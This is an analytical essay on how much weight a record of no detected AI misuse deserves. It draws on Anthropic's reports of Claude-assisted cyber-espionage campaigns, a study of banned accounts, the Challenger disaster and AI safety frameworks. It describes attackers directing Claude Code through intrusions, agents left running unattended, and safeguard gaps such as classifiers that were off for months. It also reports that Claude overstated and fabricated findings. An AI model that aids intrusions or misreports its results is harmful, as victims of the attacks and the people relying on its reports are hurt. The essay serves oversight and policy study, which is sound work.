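Suppose these results had left someone 80% sure that Claude was already useful enough to attract six such campaigns a year, with 0.6 a year as the alternative, and that half of all campaigns are eventually detected. If detection were immediate, they would have expected 1 detection in four months under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. Because no campaign was detected in that time, their confidence would have fallen from 80% to 62%. If detection took six months on average, it would have fallen only to 76%. Either way, they should still have thought danger more likely than not. Detecting one campaign in those four months would instead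 have raised their confidence to about 94%.

These inputs are invented, and someone less impressed by the tests would have chosen a lower starting value. A sceptic could fairly have said that hacking exercises are easier than attacking real networks, and the campaign partly supports this, since most of its attempts failed. But the tests did show that the model had the relevant skills, and four months without an observed campaign provided almost no further evidence on that question.

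Anthropic reported that GTG-1002 used Claude Code but didn't say which model version it ran on. Outsiders therefore can't tell which model's record of no observed misuse ended with the campaign.

### What defenders of the model can fairly claim

The campaign is some evidence in favor of monitored services. Anthropic saw an operation spread across dozens of targets, which no single victim could have seen, and it could close the accounts and warn the organizations involved. No provider could have done this if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

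But monitoring caught the campaign only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic also found evidence that the attackers had passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. Closing an attacker's account doesn't remove an intruder already inside a victim's network. The safeguards limited the harm but didn't prevent it, so they would support a claim that Anthropic stops large campaigns within weeks, but not that attackers can't use Claude for espionage.

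Claude's unreliability also limited the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. People had to check its results, which used up some of the time the attackers had saved. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that these fabrications may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. That is plausible, but nobody has published the success rate of a comparable group working without AI, so the failures may be due as much to well-defended targets.

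In late 2025, one could reasonably have argued that such errors made fully automatic attacks impractical for the time being. This argument for safety was short-lived because developers work to make models more reliable for ordinary customers, and attackers benefit from the same improvements.

### What critics disputed

Many security specialists criticized Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other organizations check whether the same group has attacked them. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the account offered no actionable intelligence and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing products could already detect. Murray pointed out that other victims had no way to find out that they had been attacked. This also affects how much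 a clean record shows, because organizations can't use unpublished indicators to find further cases.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, and had chosen not to release them publicly. The reply answers the charge that the company kept the evidence to itself, but the private sharing did not help most potential victims.

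Other critics questioned how much of the work the AI had done. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which ones ordinary tools could have done just as well. Anthropic had invited some of this doubt by describing an attack "without substantial human intervention" and by stating in the same announcement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, a claim it corrected the next day. Klein was more measured when he told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, that this was the hardest part of the operation, and that Claude waited for human review between steps.

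The attribution to China drew objections too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own, and wondered whether they had wanted someone to notice. Klein cited infrastructure and behavior that overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham told Congress that they took lunch breaks. Working hours are easy to fake, and Klein said he could not reveal all the evidence, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust.

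The Stack quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accusing Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in such regulation, and Meta, which had released open-weight models, had a commercial interest in preventing it. The offensive security specialist djnn objected that little of Anthropic's report could be verified.

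Most of these criticisms concern who the attackers were and how much of the work Claude did. The test here requires only that someone used Claude to run intrusions against many organizations, and none of these critics offered evidence that this had not happened. They are right that nobody outside Anthropic could check it, and the same is true of the biological cases.

Saade's puzzle may also have an unwelcome answer, which is that careful state hackers do use private models and Anthropic sees only the others.

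### The study of 832 banned accounts

Two campaigns are too few to show whether this kind of misuse was growing. The best available data come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The 793 cases in Verizon's report came from the first 11 months of the same work.

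The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three elements: how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Because they added the elements instead of multiplying them, an account can score highly even if one is missing, as when someone builds working malware but has no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying the misuse was, not how likely an attack was to succeed.

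The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts detected rose from about 0.5 in the first half of the year to about 1.28 in the second, roughly a 2.5-fold increase. If the true mix of attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. For example, it might have found 10% of both groups in the first half, then 25% of the higher-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group in the second.

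An improvement of that size is believable. During the year, Anthropic found GTG-2002 by ad hoc hunting, then began running detectors designed for such operations, and improved its cyber classifiers again after GTG-1002. The risk scores also draw on Anthropic's classifiers and threat intelligence, so the same behavior might have scored higher in the second half because Anthropic knew more about it.

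How the researchers chose the accounts adds more uncertainty. They included only those with enough detail to classify the user's techniques, which probably favors busy users over those who asked for little or hid their purpose well. If the amount of detail in Anthropic's case summaries changed during the year, the mix of accounts could have changed with it. The study also treats each account as one attacker, although GTG-1002 alone used many accounts. Its main comparison is between shares of a selected sample, so it can't show how fast the total number of attackers grew.

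There are some signs of a real change. Users asked for more help with work inside a victim's network. Searches for user accounts there rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, and it should have gone up if Anthropic had merely been recording each case more thoroughly. But detectors aimed at live intrusions would find more of them.

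Attackers probably became more dangerous, but by less than the jump from 33% to 56% suggests. Anthropic could estimate the change more accurately by rescoring a random sample of conversations from both halves of the year with its current detectors.

Even in this sample, few people were running intrusions the way GTG-1002 did. Only 54 of the 832 users (6.5%) had the model help them move between computers inside a victim's network. Those users had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Most of the others were preparing tools and disguising them. Someone who looked only at the typical banned account would have badly underestimated what the most capable attackers could do.

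### How the method spread in 2026

By September 2026, the way of working that Anthropic had documented in GTG-1002 had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", according to the company. The table compares the two 2025 campaigns with four that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

| Operation | Attackers, according to Anthropic | Organizations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
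| GTG-2002 | One criminal | At least 17 | Data theft and ransom demands |
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful of successful intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked spies | More than 20 | Email stolen from at least eight organizations |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Data stolen from an education company and a government agency, among others |
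| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Access keys stolen from an AI vendor |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

The hacktivist's results are the most striking, because one person broke into a third of the organizations on a list longer than GTG-1002's. The two success rates are not directly comparable, since political parties and small media outlets are usually easier targets than government agencies and large technology companies. Still, Klein said in November 2025 that the hardest part of the operation to build was the software that directs the model. Less than a year later, anyone could download programs that did much the same job, and some of the attackers in the table used them.

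Attackers had also begun to leave AI agents running unattended. The group with the undergraduates had agents search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment while its members were away, and one of its projects yielded more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. In a separate extortion case, AI agents did almost all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

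In late 2025, nobody had observed a lone attacker running such a campaign with so little human effort. Anyone who concluded from this that only well-funded groups could do it would have been wrong within months. The evidence they needed was that the difficult part was software, which people can copy and share, and the record of past misuse again did not contain it.

These are selected cases, and "every class" refers only to attackers the company investigated. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. All of them used models less capable than Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on those two models.

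The 2026 report addressed the main criticism of the earlier one. Martin notes that it included indicators of compromise and that security experts largely applauded it. In the Russian case, Microsoft had also independently linked the hotel Wi-Fi attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Anthropic's evidence pointed to the same group. GTG-1002 never had such public corroboration.

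### What other companies disclosed

Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, but it believes attackers probably use other leading models in similar ways. Other companies' disclosures partly support this, though those from 2025 describe less advanced misuse. According to The Stack, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that attackers had used its models to write basic prototypes of software for controlling infected computers, which OpenAI judged to be of low to middling maturity.

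This does not show that OpenAI's models were safer, because the company may have found less of the misuse or published less about it. Martin observes that OpenAI's reports contain less detailed analysis than Anthropic's and lack comparable indicators.

Google's known contribution was mainly to defense. Published research, including Google's intelligence on North Korean hackers, had already identified the infrastructure behind the accounts Anthropic blocked in October 2024. At the congressional hearing in December 2025, Google security executive Royal Hansen described the tools in the GTG-1002 attack as largely commodity products that defenders could use to find and fix the same weaknesses.

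Security firms can sometimes detect the use of AI in an attack without access to the provider's logs. In October 2025 the security company Volexity reported with high confidence that a group it believed to be linked to China was using language models. It had no single conclusive piece of evidence, so it relied on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on senseless decisions that a human attacker would have been unlikely to make. Unlike Anthropic's report the following month, Volexity's included indicators that others could check.

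This kind of detection depends partly on the models making mistakes. As they improve, attacks will contain fewer nonsensical decisions, and people outside the provider may be able to attribute a smaller share of cases to AI. If no AI-run intrusions are visible in the future, that could mean either that the models are harmless or that they make too few mistakes to be detected this way.

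## Deciding how much weight a clean record deserves

A company or regulator usually consults a clean record to decide what to allow next, such as keeping a model in service, releasing a successor, relaxing a safeguard, adding tools or opening the model to more people. The record helps only if the next deployment resembles the one that produced it.

### Whether the record applies to the decision

The easiest decision is whether to keep the same model in service under the same conditions, because little has changed since the record began, except that attackers may have learned something.

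A new model is harder to judge because people may succeed at misuse that the old model was too weak to support. Relaxing safeguards lets through requests that the earlier settings blocked, and a wider audience includes people the developer used to screen out.

New tools can also make an old record irrelevant. For example, a record based on chatbot conversations in March 2025 could not have covered the intrusions a criminal was running through Claude Code by June. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly because the abilities of the most advanced systems depend on prompts, tools and the software around them. It adds that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

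Someone who is unsure whether an old record applies to a new model can average the probabilities of danger with and without that record, weighted by how likely it is to apply. In the best case of the earlier example, a clean year lowered the probability that a model was dangerous from 50% to 6%. Suppose there is an even chance that its successor differs in a way that makes the record irrelevant and returns the probability to 50%. The successor then has a 28% chance of being dangerous (0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 50%). If investigators miss most cases and find the rest late, the probability is 42% for the old model and 46% for the successor, so the old record barely lowers the estimate for the successor. If the successor is much more capable, 50% may also be too low a starting point.

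### What NASA inferred from earlier flights

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. Engineers had found gas erosion on some O-rings after earlier flights, but NASA kept flying the shuttle.

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, that officials had treated the success of earlier flights with eroded O-rings as evidence of safety. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, and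 that nobody understood why the erosion varied. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of that was 79% under the engineers' estimate and almost 100% under the managers', so the safe flights favored the managers' estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The eroded O-rings were much stronger evidence, and they supported the engineers' estimate.

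A jailbreak or a disabled classifier that leads to no known harm is like the O-ring erosion on shuttle flights before Challenger, which NASA took as evidence of a safety margin. Anthropic treated the gap in its contractors' classifiers as a warning and raised its assessment of the risk. It would have repeated NASA's mistake if it had argued that eleven months without classifiers proved it had a safety margin.

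Feynman thought past experience had some value, and he criticized NASA for disregarding the history of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA objected that those rockets had carried no people. A developer with a clean record should also look at how often people have misused comparable models, including other companies', and explain why it expects its own model to be different.

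Engineers sometimes accept a component's good service history in place of some testing, and call the component "proven in use". They normally require that the design has not changed, that the new use resembles the old one, and that operators have reported all faults. Feynman describes a related rule for engines, which NASA seems to have adopted from the Federal Aviation Administration. Engineers could certify an engine for a given running time if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure. If a third engine failed early, Feynman thought the limit should fall to half of that engine's time.

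NASA gradually weakened this rule. Engineers had found cracks in one set of turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then set 1,375 seconds as the limit for all such blades, although the original margin required a limit of half that. Later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. The FAA counted a crack as a failure, but NASA began to count only a complete fracture, and Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed under this definition.

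AI deployments rarely meet the conditions for "proven in use". Developers change models and safeguards every few months, and a low detection share means most faults go unreported. Even if a deployment met all the conditions, one clean year would justify approval for only six more months under a rule like the FAA's. A developer can also keep its record clean, as NASA did, by deciding after an incident that only something worse counts.

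### What AI safety rules accept

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough for a model with dangerous capabilities. It lists evidence that could show malicious users cannot get dangerous help, including the "prevalence of jailbreaks identified via monitoring and reports, in historical deployments", red-teaming, and the results of jailbreak bounties.

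OpenAI would therefore count failures of its safeguards rather than cases of misuse. This is more informative because jailbreaks are far more common than catastrophes, and testers can look for them without waiting for an attacker. The count could still be low because monitoring misses jailbreaks. The framework partly addresses this by suggesting that red teams also test the monitors and try to create accounts undetected.

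The framework comes closest to accepting the absence of observed misuse as evidence of safety when it discusses trusted users. OpenAI can widen access in stages while watching for abuse, so each stage provides some evidence for the next. However, later users may be less trustworthy than the first ones. For models that might cause harm on their own, the evidence the framework lists does include past deployments with "no significant evidence of unexpected value alignment failures". A footnote on new kinds of severe risk warns that developers may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

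OpenAI also limits when it can rely on old evidence. It may have to reassess an existing model if it releases the weights, lets users train the model further or adds significant features.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. Under this framework, risk assessments can draw on experience with other deployed models and on monitoring after release (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI has sometimes done the reverse of arguing from a clean record, treating a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The company's rules may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

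The European Union has more explicit rules for carrying a judgment of safety from one model to another. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting call the code voluntary and say they expected the part for these models to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

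Under the code, a company may treat a model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if:

- the company released it before the code's publication in July 2025, or completed a full assessment that found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office;
- the company has "sufficient visibility" into the model's design, capabilities and safeguards;
- there are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that the risk is unacceptable.

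Another model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions. The company must not foresee any "materially different" way for the harm to occur. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be "lower than or equal to" the reference model's, apart from minor differences. There must also be "no known differences", including in safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A company with such a model can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires.

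These conditions work well when a developer moves to a new model, because they require a direct comparison of capabilities and safeguards. A more capable successor would normally fail the benchmark condition, even if its predecessor had a very clean record.

The conditions are weaker on misuse that is missed or discovered late. A company may have no reasonable grounds for concern because the model is safe, or because nobody has found the misuse. For a model released before July 2025, the code accepts the release date in place of a full assessment. The conditions do not address what share of misuse the company would notice, how long cases take to surface, or whether skilled attackers could hide. Samwald and colleagues do require a wide safety margin for uncertainty about the reference model, and other parts of the code require companies to monitor models after release and track serious incidents.

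If a reference model loses its status, a company that relied on it to skip assessments of another model has six months to find a new reference model or carry out those assessments. Suppose a model had lost its reference status for cyberattacks because of the discovery of GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025. A company relying on it could have kept the other model's exemption until mid-March 2026, perhaps long enough to replace both models.

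### The completed example

The table combines the corrections for a model with one clean year. The last column is for someone who began with a 50% probability that the model was dangerous, meaning it leads to 3 cases a year instead of 0.3. In the last row, both rates count only cases involving skilled attackers.

| What the calculation assumes | Upper limit on cases a year | Probability of danger after the clean year |
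|---|---|---|
| Investigators notice every case at once | 3 | 6% |
| They notice only 20% of cases | 15 | 37% |
| Those cases also take six months on average to surface | About 26 | 42% |
| Attackers are skilled, and investigators notice only 5% of their cases, with the same delay | About 106 | 48% |

The figure of 106 is an upper limit on how much misuse occurred, and the true number could be zero. The table does not cover catastrophic misuse, which is too rare for a clean year to reveal much even with perfect detection.

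### What someone can conclude from the record

Suppose the record concerns computer intrusions through a monitored service. Three people might describe it as follows.

| Version | Statement |
|---|---|
| Overstated | Millions of people used the model for a year without misusing it, so it is safe. |
| Justified | In one year, investigators found nobody using this version, under these safeguards, to break into networks. If they eventually notice one case in five, after six months on average, there were probably no more than about 26 cases, unless skilled attackers were responsible for most of them. This is not a reason to publish the weights, relax the safeguards or rule out catastrophic misuse. |
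| Too dismissive | Investigators miss most misuse, so a clean year is worthless. |

People who overstate what a clean record shows treat undetected misuse as misuse that did not happen, and they ignore the conditions under which the model was used. Dismissing the record is also a mistake, because misuse on a large scale would probably have been detected. Under the same assumptions, 100 cases a year would lead to about 11 detections, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 85,000. A critic who predicted misuse on that scale, mostly by ordinary criminals, should accept that it did not happen.

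A record like this can change a decision only when the other evidence already puts the model close to the threshold for approval. Suppose a regulator will approve a model only if the probability that it is dangerous is below 10%, and tests have put that probability at 12%. After adjustment for missed and late cases, the clean year has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which lowers the probability to 9%, just below the limit. If the tests had put it at 30%, the same year would lower it only to 24%, still too high for approval.

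### Where the record fits in a safety case

A developer can build a safety case for a dangerous model without relying on a clean record. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), the developer claims that safeguards keep the expected harm from misuse of its model below a fixed threshold.

To support the claim, experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to fulfill them. The developer measures how long this takes and adds time for the accounts that a real attacker would lose to bans. It then estimates how many novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, would be willing to spend that long, and how many would succeed. Finally, it compares the resulting risk with what the risk would have been if it had never deployed the model.

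The developer keeps testing after release because people will find new ways around safeguards and more people will try, as the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains. The red team, which can include bug bounty participants, monitors black markets and social media for new methods. The developer has to act before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer can reduce a rising risk within one month of identifying it, though they call the month an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

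A clean record is a poor guide to whether misuse has recently begun. Suppose a new jailbreak leads to ten cases of misuse on the same day. If people independently notice 20% of cases after an average delay of six months, the chance that anyone will know of a case within a month is only 27%. Reducing the average delay to one month would raise the chance to 74%. A tester who found the jailbreak could report it the same day.

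The one-month limit also does not help with a problem the developer has not identified. Clymer and colleagues therefore include a separate claim that safeguards will stay in place and remain effective throughout the deployment. For Anthropic's contractors, such a claim about the biological classifiers would have been false for about eleven months.

The record is more useful for checking the developer's estimates. If the developer expects to detect ten attempts by novices in a year and detects none, it has probably overestimated how many people try or how well it can detect them. It should find out which, perhaps by planting test attempts, before lowering its estimate of the risk.

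Observed cases can also show that a safety case has the wrong scope. The example safety case assumes that the model can cause the harm in question only by helping novices. All five of Anthropic's biological cases involved trained scientists, whatever their intentions, so a developer with similar users would struggle to defend that assumption.

### How to make silence more informative

Better monitoring can strengthen the evidence from a clean record more than a long wait can. Suppose a developer improves its monitoring until it detects half of all cases, with an average delay of one month. One clean year would then give an upper limit of about 6.5 cases a year instead of 26. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous would lower that to 22% instead of 42%. With the old monitoring, reaching the same limit would take about two years and nine months, and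 the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

The developer could demonstrate this improvement with planted attempts. If staff found 25 of 50, the detection share would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64%. A cautious analyst would use 36%, which gives an upper limit of about 9 cases a year. The developer should repeat the test whenever it changes its monitoring.

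Developers and critics should make their predictions before they see the results. Before release, a developer could publish how many cases of misuse it expects to detect in the first six months if the model is dangerous, and how many if it is not. Critics could publish their own numbers, so that finding few cases would count against anyone who had predicted many. Anthropic did something similar when it predicted how often effective public jailbreaks would be available.

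Developers should also publish how much they searched. Useful figures include how many conversations their software scanned, how many it could not scan or store, how many it flagged, how many flagged conversations staff read, and how many cases they confirmed. The account of the contractors' conversations gives several of these numbers, so readers can see how 133 million conversations were narrowed to 62 that needed a closer look. Anthropic's threat reports don't include comparable totals.

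Outsiders also need dates to estimate delays. The EU code already requires companies to give the AI Office the start and end dates of serious incidents. Companies must file an initial report within 2 to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm, and within five days for serious cyberattacks. They could publish the start and end dates without revealing how the attacks worked.

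Outsiders need to check these figures because a developer benefits from a clean record. The code requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. Evaluators can use this access to measure what a model can do, but not to learn whether the company overlooked misuse. To check for overlooked misuse, an auditor would have to choose the planted attempts, read a random sample of conversations and see unpublished cases. The auditor could protect users' privacy by working inside the company's systems and publishing only totals.

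Companies have made few commitments of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study covered written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice than they promise.

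Finally, a developer should say in advance what would make it withdraw its claim. The EU code requires companies to list foreseeable conditions under which their justification for a model would no longer hold, and OpenAI's governance framework makes a similar commitment. For a claim based on a clean record, those conditions could include:

- a confirmed case of the stated kind of misuse, whoever finds it;
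- a planted test in which staff find less than a stated share of the attempts;
- the discovery that a safeguard or its logging was off for longer than a stated time;
- a new version, a new tool, weaker safeguards or a wider audience;
- misuse of a similar model that attackers could probably repeat on this one.

These conditions need numbers and dates. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and that some had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. A developer that changes a condition should publish the old wording, the new wording and its reasons. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell a sensible revision from a change like NASA's, under which cracked turbine blades no longer counted as failures.
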